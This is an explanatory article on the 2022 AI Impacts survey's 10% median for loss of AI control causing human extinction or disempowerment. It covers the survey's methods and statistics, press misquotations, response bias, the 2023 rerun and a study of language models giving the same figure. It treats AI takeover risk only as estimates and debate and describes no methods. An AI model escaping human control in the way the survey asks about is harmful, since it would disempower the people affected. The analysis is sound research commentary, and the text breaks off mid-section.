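# The 2022 survey finding that AI researchers put a median 10% on failure to control AI causing human extinction or disempowerment

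## The 2022 survey and the question it asked

In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed several thousand researchers who had published machine learning papers about the future of artificial intelligence. One question, put to a random part of the sample, asked how likely it was that humans would be unable to control future advanced AI systems and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer among the 162 people who replied was 10%. That figure became one of the most quoted in the 2023 public debate over AI risk. Critics have objected that 162 people cannot represent a whole field. AI Impacts has since put the same question to a larger sample and found the same median.

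### AI Impacts and the 2016 survey

AI Impacts, based in Berkeley, California, studies how fast AI is progressing and what may follow from it. In 2022, its cofounder and lead researcher, Katja Grace, was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Grace led the group's Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

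Grace and John Salvatier ran the original survey in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and gave each person a random selection of questions from a long list. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences and kept almost every question word for word, so that a change in the answers would reflect a change in opinion and not in the questionnaire. Zhang and other colleagues also ran a survey in 2019, but they reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so much of their data is not comparable with the 2016 or 2022 results.

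### Who received the questionnaire

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the recruitment process. Grace's team began with everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Another group wanted to survey the same people, so the organisers divided them at random between the two projects. Grace's team then looked for email addresses in the conference papers, other public data and the records of the earlier surveys, and wrote to about 4,271 people. It accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, and 738 people replied, or 17% of those contacted.

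Of the 738 respondents, 536 (73%) finished the survey, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

A survey about the dangers of AI might attract people who already worry about them. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) describes two precautions the team took against this. The invitation used very broad terms and did not mention AI risk. Most invitations also offered money, to draw in people with no particular interest in the subject; the team settled on $50 for the final round after trying different amounts. Most recipients therefore had little indication that the survey covered AI risk when they decided whether to take part, though this does not show how well the precautions worked.

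### Why most people saw only some of the questions

The full questionnaire runs to 42 printed pages. Its topics include when AI will be able to do about thirty specific tasks, the automation of whole occupations, the causes of past progress, the chance of a sudden acceleration, and the value of safety research. Nobody answered all of it, because AI Impacts sent most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey to the 15 minutes or so it had told them to expect.

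The numbers of answers therefore vary a great deal from one question to the next. For 2022, the date of human-level machine intelligence rests on 461 respondents, the priority of AI safety research on 263 and the full automation of labour on 202. A low count on a question mostly reflects how many people the software sent to it. Since chance decided who saw what, the people who received a given question should resemble the rest of the respondents, give or take the luck of the draw. (There was one exception. People who had taken part in 2016 or 2019 got a slightly longer survey that repeated their old questions, so that the team could follow the same individuals over time.)

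Much of the questionnaire was about timing, and little of it concerned extinction. The first report on the survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), began with the forecast of a 50% chance by 2059 of machines that beat human workers at everything. It also reported that 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

### The three questions about catastrophe

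The 2016 survey already included an outcomes question. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

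That last label gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent could reasonably count other things as "extremely bad", such as a terrible war or a lasting dictatorship. In 2016 the median answer for this category was 5%, and no one could tell how much of that was for extinction and how much for lesser disasters. Grace wrote that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and so added two questions in 2022 that name the catastrophe explicitly. A subset of respondents each received only one of the two. One, the control question, is the source of the 10% figure. The other, the general question, has the same ending but does not mention control.

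| | What brings the result about | The result | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | one probability |
| General question | "future AI advances" | the same words as in the control question | one probability |
| Outcomes question | HLMI, which respondents must assume will exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | a share of 100%, split among five results |

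The outcomes question in this table is conditional on HLMI arriving, but the two new questions are not. A person who doubts that such machines are possible could therefore answer 20% to the old question and 5% to a new one without contradiction. None of the three questions sets a deadline, so the answers to the control question do not separate respondents who were thinking of the next thirty years from those who were thinking of the next thousand.

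The new questions also combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a phrase that AI Impacts did not define further. The phrase most naturally means that humanity loses power over its own future in a way that is as bad as extinction, or nearly so. That would include a world where people survive but can never again decide anything important. Reporting the median as the chance that AI "kills everyone" therefore leaves out disempowerment.

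In the exported questionnaire, the new pair of questions appears near the end, after the material on AI safety. One of the safety blocks quotes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Some respondents may have read this argument a minute or two before giving a probability, but the export does not preserve the order in which respondents saw the questions.

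### The results

Grace published the medians on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, gives fuller statistics for the two new questions and shows the results from both years side by side. Its column for the outcomes question covers only the worst category.

| 2022 results | Control question | General question | Outcomes question, "extremely bad" |
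|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 162 | 149 | 559 |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 20.5% | 15.7% | 14% |
| Standard deviation | 26.2 points | 22.1 points | – |
| Interquartile range | 29 points | 19 points | – |
| Share answering 10% or more | – | – | 48% |
| Share answering 0% | – | – | 25% |

The standard deviation and the interquartile range both measure how spread out the answers are. The interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers, with a quarter of respondents below it and a quarter above. For the control question, that band is 29 percentage points wide. Since no answer can be below zero, the top of the band must be at least 29%, so roughly one in four respondents put the chance of losing control with catastrophic results at 29% or more. The median is 10%, so half of respondents answered 10% or less.

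The narrower of the two new questions had the higher median. Any catastrophe caused by human failure to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so one person answering both questions could not consistently give the control question the higher probability. But different people answered the two questions. Grace called the result weird on the day of publication.

The ambiguity of the old "extremely bad" category had prompted the new questions. Grace guessed from the 5% and 10% medians that much of that category refers to disasters on the level of extinction. The figures fit that reading. If respondents had mostly had ordinary disasters in mind, explicitly mentioning extinction should have lowered the numbers considerably, and it did not. However, the comparison is between groups who answered under different assumptions.

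### What a median of 10% says

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Nine invented respondents are enough to show how the two come apart. Say that their answers to the control question are 0, 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80%. The fifth of the nine is 10%, so the median is 10%. Together they add up to 186, and a ninth of that is 20.7%, the mean. (The nine also have an interquartile range of 29 points and a standard deviation of about 26, so they make a fair miniature of the real 162.)

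The mean is twice the median because an answer can be at most 10 points below the median but up to 90 points above it. In the example, the person at 80% contributes almost 9 of the mean's 20.7 points. If that answer were 45%, the mean would drop to 16.8% and the median would not change. Both are legitimate summaries. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and a few extreme answers can hardly move it. The mean takes the size of every answer into account, so a worried minority has more influence on it.

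The median of 10% is the probability given by the middle respondent, though it is often misread as "10% of researchers expect extinction". It is almost no guide to how many people think the catastrophe likely. If "expect" means giving a probability above 50%, one of the nine respondents in the example expects the catastrophe. Four would if the top four answers had been 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and none would if the highest had been 45%, but the median is 10% in all three cases. Grace warned against the same mistake with the outcomes question, where the median probability of extremely bad results was 5%. The share of respondents who thought such results at least as likely as not is also on record for that question, at 9%.

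Respondents also disagreed widely. On the outcomes question, 25% gave the worst category no chance, while 48% gave it at least one chance in ten, so the median of 5% does not reflect a consensus near that figure. Answers to the control question varied even more, so its median of 10% does not reflect a consensus either.

On average, respondents in 2022 gave the worst category less probability than any of the other four. The mean probabilities were 24% for extremely good results, 26% for results that are good on balance, 18% for more or less neutral ones, 17% for results that are bad on balance and 14% for extremely bad ones. Good results got half of the total and bad ones 31%. The medians, from best to worst, were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5%. Each person's five answers had to total 100%, so the means do too, apart from rounding. The medians add up to only 60%, which is possible because the middle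 answer in each category may come from a different person.

Of the three questions, only the outcomes question was asked before 2022. Its median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the median doesn't reflect an increase in high estimates. The mean rose from 9% to 14%, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% to 9%.

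## How the figure entered public debate

Grace published the first results on 4 August 2022 in a post that presented the 10% as one end of a range. The post's third item, headed "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", gave the medians for both the control question and the general question. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) By the following spring, columnists and campaigners were quoting the survey to very large audiences, and the best-known of them quoted only the 10%.

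### From a blog post to the opinion pages

By the end of May 2023, AI Impacts' page about the survey listed ten notable citations. One is a 2022 academic paper by John Nay on law and AI. The other nine are press pieces from 2023. Five appeared in the *New York Times*: Ezra Klein's *This Changes Everything*; *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin; articles by David Wallace-Wells and German Lopez; and Klein's interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper. The remaining four are The Economist's *How generative models could go wrong* and articles in Vox, Bloomberg and Politico.

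A talk missing from this list may have done more to spread the figure than any of the articles on it. On 9 March 2023, in *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin told an audience that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct from failing to control AI. The statistic came up three times, once in an opening clip and twice from the stage. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, and had already shown their slides to heads of institutions and media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The talk has reached 3.6 million views, according to the Center's web page on it. Mathias Sundin wrote in a May 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, that the claim had been around since the end of 2022 but gained momentum with this talk.

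Harris and Raskin spent much of the talk on dangers nearer than extinction, such as voice cloning and surveillance. They told the audience that they had not come to discuss an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI improves itself until it is smarter than humans and then does terrible harm, though they called that a real concern.

Three days later, Klein quoted the control question in full and gave the median reply, which he called hard to fathom. The guest essay by Harari and colleagues, published on 24 March, opens with passengers boarding an airplane after half the engineers who built it have warned of a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. The same day, the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023) listed the claim about AI researchers first among its "major takeaways". In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published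 on 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) replaced the airplane with an asteroid that half of all astronomers give at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

Later writers often took the figure from these versions rather than from the survey. The Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (May 2023) describes the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) credits the 2022 survey but reports that "nearly half" of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment.

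### What changed in the retelling

| Version | Who gave the estimate | What the 10% refers to | Changes from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control question | 162 respondents | human inability to control AI, causing extinction or similar disempowerment | – |
| Klein | "A.I. experts" | the full question, then "wiping out humanity" | the paraphrase drops disempowerment |
| Harris and Raskin | "50% of AI researchers" | extinction "from our inability to control AI" | respondents become the field; disempowerment is gone |
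| Harari and colleagues | half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems" | 738 replaces 162; control is gone |
| Tegmark | "half of AI researchers" | "human extinction" | respondents become the field; disempowerment and control are both gone |
| Jacobin | "nearly half" of the researchers surveyed | extinction or disempowerment from advanced AI | the 48% from the outcomes question joins the wording of the newer questions |

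Because the median was 10%, it is fair to say that half of respondents gave at least 10%. Saying that half of "AI researchers" did is more of a leap, because it assumes that the people who answered think like the people who did not.

The figure of "over 700" is wrong because it counts everyone who answered any part of the survey. It was an easy mistake to make from the AI Impacts page that Harari and colleagues and Tegmark both linked to. There, AI Impacts gives the total of 738 near the top, says that "a subset" received the new questions, and puts no count beside either median.

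Shortening the outcome to "extinction" attributes the whole 10% to extinction, when the question also covered disempowerment. Extinction alone could account for nearly all of that figure or very little of it.

Leaving out control creates a less obvious mismatch between question and answer. A catastrophe "from future A.I. systems" is close to the subject of the survey's general question, which had a median answer of 5%. Harari and colleagues, like Tegmark, therefore described the general question but gave the 10% median from the question about control. Sundin accused all of these writers of picking the question with the higher risk, and none of the passages in the table mentions the lower figure. Harris and Raskin, however, did keep the reference to control that goes with their number.

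The outcomes question adds to the confusion because 48% of its respondents, close to half, gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" results. In March 2023 the NBC presenter Lester Holt interviewed Harris and Raskin. According to a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Video Link*, Holt said that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This is close to the outcomes question but omits its assumption that HLMI will exist. Raskin replied with the airplane comparison and "50% of the engineers", as if the two results were the same. Jacobin attached "nearly half" to the phrase about disempowerment, which is not in the outcomes question. The control question cannot be the source of "nearly half" either, since at least half of its respondents answered 10% or more.

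An accurate statement of the figure is only a few words longer than the popular versions. In a 2022 survey of authors at two machine learning conferences, the median answer from 162 people was a 10% probability that human inability to control future advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

### Why the number caught on

The popular versions, "half of AI researchers" and "10%", are short enough to fit on a slide or in the first paragraph of a column, and they are easy to turn into a question about boarding a plane. The full range of answers, from no risk to very high risk, is much harder to turn into a story.

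The figure also comes from people who work on the technology. The headline of Wallace-Wells's article, *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us*, only makes sense because of who the respondents were. Klein used the figure in the same way, asking readers whether they would work on something they believed to be that dangerous. Both the headline and the question point to an apparent conflict between what people in the field believe and what they do, and neither depends much on whether the respondents are good forecasters.

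The figure also countered the belief that "nobody who works in AI is worried about AI existential risk". In the 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace wrote that many people took this for granted, and gave that as a reason for surveying researchers. If researchers were that confident, Grace wrote, the public would be right to feel reassured, so even uncertain guesses are informative if they show that researchers are not. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the median is 5% or 10%. Grace added that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and that readers should treat them as rough estimates.

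The airplane comparison suggests a firmer estimate than the survey could provide. Engineers can inspect an airplane before it takes off, and passengers will know within hours whether it has crashed. The survey's respondents, answering some months before the release of ChatGPT, were estimating the risk from systems that did not yet exist, over no fixed period. Sundin objected that there was no airplane or even a blueprint for one, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. This is a good reason to doubt the precision of the 10%, but it does not show that the real risk is lower.

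The comparison was still in use in September 2026, when Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning them before take-off of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. This version places the danger in the next generation of aircraft, which is closer to what the survey asked about.

### Estimates by individuals

The survey's median is also easy to confuse with the personal estimates of well-known people. Axios collected several of these in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. These are not all estimates of the same thing, because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

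In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. This was one person's estimate, and it was for a different event from the one in the survey, which was human extinction or disempowerment caused by failure to control AI.

### The same number from language models

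In November 2026 the 10% figure appeared again, this time in answers from AI systems. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) sent the general question, word for word, to language models from dozens of developers and analysed the answers of 241 models. The prompt asked for a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The models had no web access, and Kauk ran every query five times and averaged the results. Kauk compared the models' answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

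| Answers to the general question | 241 language models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median is twice the researchers' median for the same question and matches the figure the press had taken from the control question. Loss of control was also the cause given in 88% of the models' answers.

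Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments. The question and the published answers to it may have been in the models' training data, and 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. The close agreement between models also suggests this, since systems trained on much of the same text could easily settle on similar numbers. Kauk found even closer agreement among models released since March 2026. Someone who asks several chatbots the question could therefore wrongly conclude that there is a consensus among researchers.

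This does not prove that the 2022 survey is the source. The 18% covers any mention of experts or forecasters, not only references to AI Impacts. Training data could also contain the 2023 survey, which found the same median for the control question, and personal estimates such as Hinton's. The models may have combined many human estimates into something near 10%. The prompt may also have influenced the answers, because it listed loss of control among the possible causes, while the researchers' question had no such list.

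Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2% at the most expensive. This is hard to explain if the models memorised a single number. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers withhold published estimates from the training data.

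## Whether 162 answers can speak for AI researchers

In April 2023, a month after *The AI Dilemma*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that the 10% figure came from only 162 people. Other critics have made the same point. Those 162 were 22% of the 738 people who took part in the survey, and under 4% of the roughly 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted.

Most respondents probably never saw the control question, because the software sent it only to a random part of the sample. These percentages therefore don't show how many people declined to answer it. The AI Impacts results page has no count of the people who saw the question in 2022. For 2023, Grace reports in the AI Impacts FAQ that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and that 90% answered the question people skipped most. At those rates, between 169 and 180 people would have seen the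 control question in 2022, and between 7 and 18 of them would have skipped it.

Bias from people leaving the survey early is harder to rule out. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, but in 2022 only 73% did. The control question seems to have come late in the 2022 questionnaire, so as many as 202 people may have left before they could receive it. For 2023, Grace considers a worst case in which everyone who left belonged to the least worried part of the sample, and finds that the medians stay at 5%. The same assumption for 2022 would put the true median at about the 51st lowest of the 162 answers, which could be well under 10%. The assumption is extreme, since people also leave surveys because they are busy or bored, but the 2023 completion rate does not rule it out for 2022.

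### How far chance could move the median

Even if everyone had finished the survey, the software might by chance have given the control question to an unusually worried group. The size of this sampling error depends mainly on the number of answers, not on the share of the field they represent.

Suppose the 162 respondents are a random sample from a larger group. Each is then as likely to be below that group's true median as above it, so the number below is like the number of heads in 162 coin tosses, which falls between 69 and 93 about 95% of the time. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the range from the 69th to the 94th is therefore a 95% interval for the true median.

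In the data that AI Impacts published, 100 of the 162 people gave answers below 20%, so the 94th-lowest answer, the upper end of the median's interval, is below 20%. The lower end is the 69th-lowest answer, which cannot be above the median of 10%. It is probably 5% or 10%, because it is only a dozen places from the middle and people tend to guess in round numbers. The mean's 95% interval is easier to calculate. With a standard deviation of 26.2 points, it runs from about 16.5% to 24.5%.

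Some accounts of the survey say that 81 people, exactly half of the 162, answered 10% or more, but given the median of 10%, the true number is almost certainly 82 or more. With 162 answers ranked from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If only 81 people had answered 10% or more, the 81st answer would be below 10%, so the 82nd would have to be above 10% for the median to be 10%. That would mean nobody had answered exactly 10%, which is hard to believe for such a natural guess.

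### The 83% who never replied

Random assignment makes the 162 resemble the other respondents, but it can't make them resemble the 3,500 or so people who never replied. If those people hold different opinions, the survey has non-response bias, which a bigger sample does not remove. The 2023 survey found the same 10% median from four times as many answers, but AI Impacts recruited people in much the same way, so both surveys could share the same bias.

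In January 2024 a commenter called lilly pointed out, in the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% before they will publish a survey. AI Impacts had 15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts therefore did no worse than others, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

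Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received an invitation in 2023 but did not take part. She explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally ignores emails from strangers who want more work from her. She suspects that the people who do answer have less email to deal with or are keen to make their voices heard, and so are more likely to be junior.

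The available data support Mitchell on seniority. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors at the same two conferences. Their report, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of a researcher's output and citations) than non-respondents and more often worked in universities. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

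| Group in 2023 | Likelihood of responding, compared with the overall rate | Opinions of those who responded |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as academics |
| Women | 66% | less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | no significant link between citations and the forecast date of HLMI |
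| People who took their first degree in Asia | 84% | median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for Europe and North America |

Senior researchers and people in industry were under-represented, but there is little sign that this raised the estimates. If anything, the missing answers from Asia lowered them.

This comparison cannot detect a difference of opinion between two people of the same age, job and background. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions because too many of them, in his view, came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. There is very little evidence of how common this kind of non-response bias is. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they feared consequences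 of such research, such as more attention for long-term risks at the expense of present problems. Based on this, Grace says that something like a tenth of non-respondents might stay away because of their views, and thinks the real share is probably lower.

The median would not change much if a tenth of the non-respondents, about 350 people in 2022, had all given the lowest possible answer. If the remaining non-respondents thought like the respondents, the true median would be near the 74th lowest of the 162 answers, which is within the range that sampling error allows.

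In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how much response bias could change the results. About 40% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano thought even a factor of two would be surprising for a survey described to recipients as being about "progress in AI". He considered the difference in response rates between some demographic groups, a factor of about 1.5, a more realistic guide, which would reduce the 40% to about 30%.

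The 10% median on the control question is less secure than this suggests. If only 82 of the 162 people (51%) answered 10% or more, and such people were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 41% and the true median would be below 10%. A true median of 20% would require a stronger bias in the other direction, with people who held estimates that high responding at no more than 62% of the rate of everyone else.

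### Evidence that the bias was small

AI Impacts kept AI risk out of the invitation and described the subject on the first page of the 2022 questionnaire only as progress in AI. Some recipients may still have recognised the organisers, so Grace tried different names and logos on the invitations. These included Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI, and no logo. Every logo combination had a response rate of 8–9% before further reminders. Grace does not call this a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation varied too. A logo could also have attracted some people and put off a similar number of others without changing the response rate.

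In a 2023 pilot, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. Offering more does not seem to help further. When lilly suggested paying a smaller sample $100 each, Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 and that, if anything, fewer people had responded.

The best evidence on whether worried researchers skewed the results comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them "very little" or "a little", the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. Extra participation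 by people who worry about AI risk would therefore raise the estimates, but the 5% does not depend on them. This comparison cannot show whether uninterested people who spent a quarter of an hour on the survey think like uninterested people who didn't take it.

Most of this evidence is from 2023, and the AI Impacts FAQ uses it to defend a median of at least 5%, taking several questions together. The FAQ gives no separate figure for the control question among people who had thought little about the subject. The case that a typical researcher sees some real risk is therefore stronger than the case for a median of 10% on the control question.

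Grace's surveys have never had a median below 5% on any question about such outcomes, but Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey had a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome, according to the AI Impacts results page. Their question was similar but not identical, so the wording could explain the difference as easily as the sample could.

### Missing conferences and the source of the money

Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts does not recruit at AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES. She was criticising the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues, but her objection applies even more to the 2022 survey, which covered only two. A higher response rate would not fix this, because researchers who publish only at ethics conferences were never invited. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample, but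 this does not answer Mitchell, because none of the four new venues specialises in ethics. The 2022 figure describes the views of researchers who published at two machine learning conferences, so it can't be extended to the whole field if AI ethicists count as AI researchers.

Other critics distrust the survey because of its funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. One of these organisations, Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2023 survey. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, encouraged the project but never paid for it because FTX went bankrupt.

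Grace argues in the FAQ that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money also goes to respondents. Grace writes that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce the same bias to please funders. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI Impacts distorted the results, and outsiders can check the figures because the anonymised answers are public. Funding could still influence which questions a survey includes. A group with other backers might have left out extinction, but that would not change how the 162 people answered.

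### Two other samples

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers independently of AI Impacts, and first reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Grace's FAQ gives the London survey a response rate of 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, but the 4% includes only the responses that the London team analysed, while the 15% includes everyone who answered any question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the London survey's response rate as 7.6%, counting everyone who started it.

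| | AI Impacts, 2022 | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | about 4,271 | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Payment | offered to most | $50 | none |
| Started or partly answered | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 536 (13%) | about 2,640 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |

On either measure AI Impacts did about twice as well or better, and payment may be part of the reason.

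O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters. Instead of asking for the probability of extinction, they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common category, with 11%. Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because a researcher can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misuse that is already happening. But it is evidence against the idea that half the field is preoccupied with extinction, which is how some readers interpreted the airplane comparison.

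An audience at Harvard in March 2026 shows how people can answer a survey when they have chosen to come because of its subject. They came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the talk. Before it, their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%, and 57% of them put it at 40% or more. AI Impacts' 2022 respondents had a mean of 15.7% on the general question, which had nearly the same wording.

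The 2022 respondents clearly did not resemble that audience, though a milder form of self-selection would be much harder to see. The gap could also have other causes. Kestin and Soares point out that they surveyed a different kind of population, more than two years after AI Impacts' 2023 survey, when AI had become far more capable. They also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number.

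## The question asked again, and what its answers mean

AI Impacts asked researchers the control question again in October 2023, and the median answer was again 10%. This time 661 people answered, about four times as many as in 2022. The larger sample also helps with an oddity in the 2022 results: the control question drew higher estimates than the general question, even though it covers only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and the general question covers all of them.

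### The 2023 survey

For the rerun, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS or ICML, as before, or at four added venues: ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They received 2,778 responses. Almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team registered its survey and analysis plans in advance and released the results in January 2024. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final paper in October 2025.

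The team also added a version of the general question that ends "within the next 100 years". Each respondent got only one of the three extinction questions. About half got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the other two. Nearly everyone also answered the outcomes question.

| 2023 results | Control question | General question | General question, next 100 years | Outcomes question, "extremely bad" |
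|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 661 | 1,321 | 655 | 2,704 |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 19.4% | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9% |
| Standard deviation | 26 points | 23 points | 22.2 points | – |
| Share answering 10% or more | 51% | 47% | 41% | 38% |

The control and general questions had the same medians and interquartile ranges as in 2022, even though OpenAI had since released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of HLMI had moved thirteen years closer, to 2047. The 10% figure had also become famous. If respondents had simply been repeating it, the median for the general question should have moved towards 10%, but it stayed at 5%.

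Answers to the outcomes question changed more. The mean probability given to "extremely bad" results fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. This probably doesn't reflect a general loss of worry, because the means for the other two repeated questions moved by only about a percentage point.

The 100-year version has a deadline, which the 2022 questions lacked. With it, the mean was only 1.8 points lower and the median was the same, so most of the risk respondents had in mind seems to fall within the next century.

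### Why the narrower event got the higher number

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. Let A be a catastrophe that AI advances cause, and let C be the condition that it comes about because humans cannot control AI. Then

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C given A).

The last factor is at most 1, so P(A and C) cannot exceed P(A). Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks 70% of such catastrophes would come from loss of control should answer 7% to the control question.

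No respondent broke this rule, because nobody saw both questions. But each respondent got one of the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. Their averages should therefore have roughly followed the rule, but in both years they did not.

The medians make this gap look larger than it is. People tend to guess in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. In 2023, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more to the control question, compared with 47% for the general question. If another 4% of those asked the general question had answered 10% instead of 5%, both medians would have been 10%.

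AI Impacts offered two explanations in 2022. One was noise, meaning that the people who got the control question might have happened to be more worried. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

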